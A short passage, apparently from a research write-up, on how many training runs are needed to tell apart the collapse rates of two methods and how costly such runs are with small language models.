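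The computing time needed to compare methods is a serious obstacle. If one method collapsed in 10 of 25 runs and another in 15 of 25, the difference could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size takes about 100 runs per method. That may be practical for small networks that write BF, but each of Lee and colleagues' runs with a small language model took about 48 hours of GPU time.
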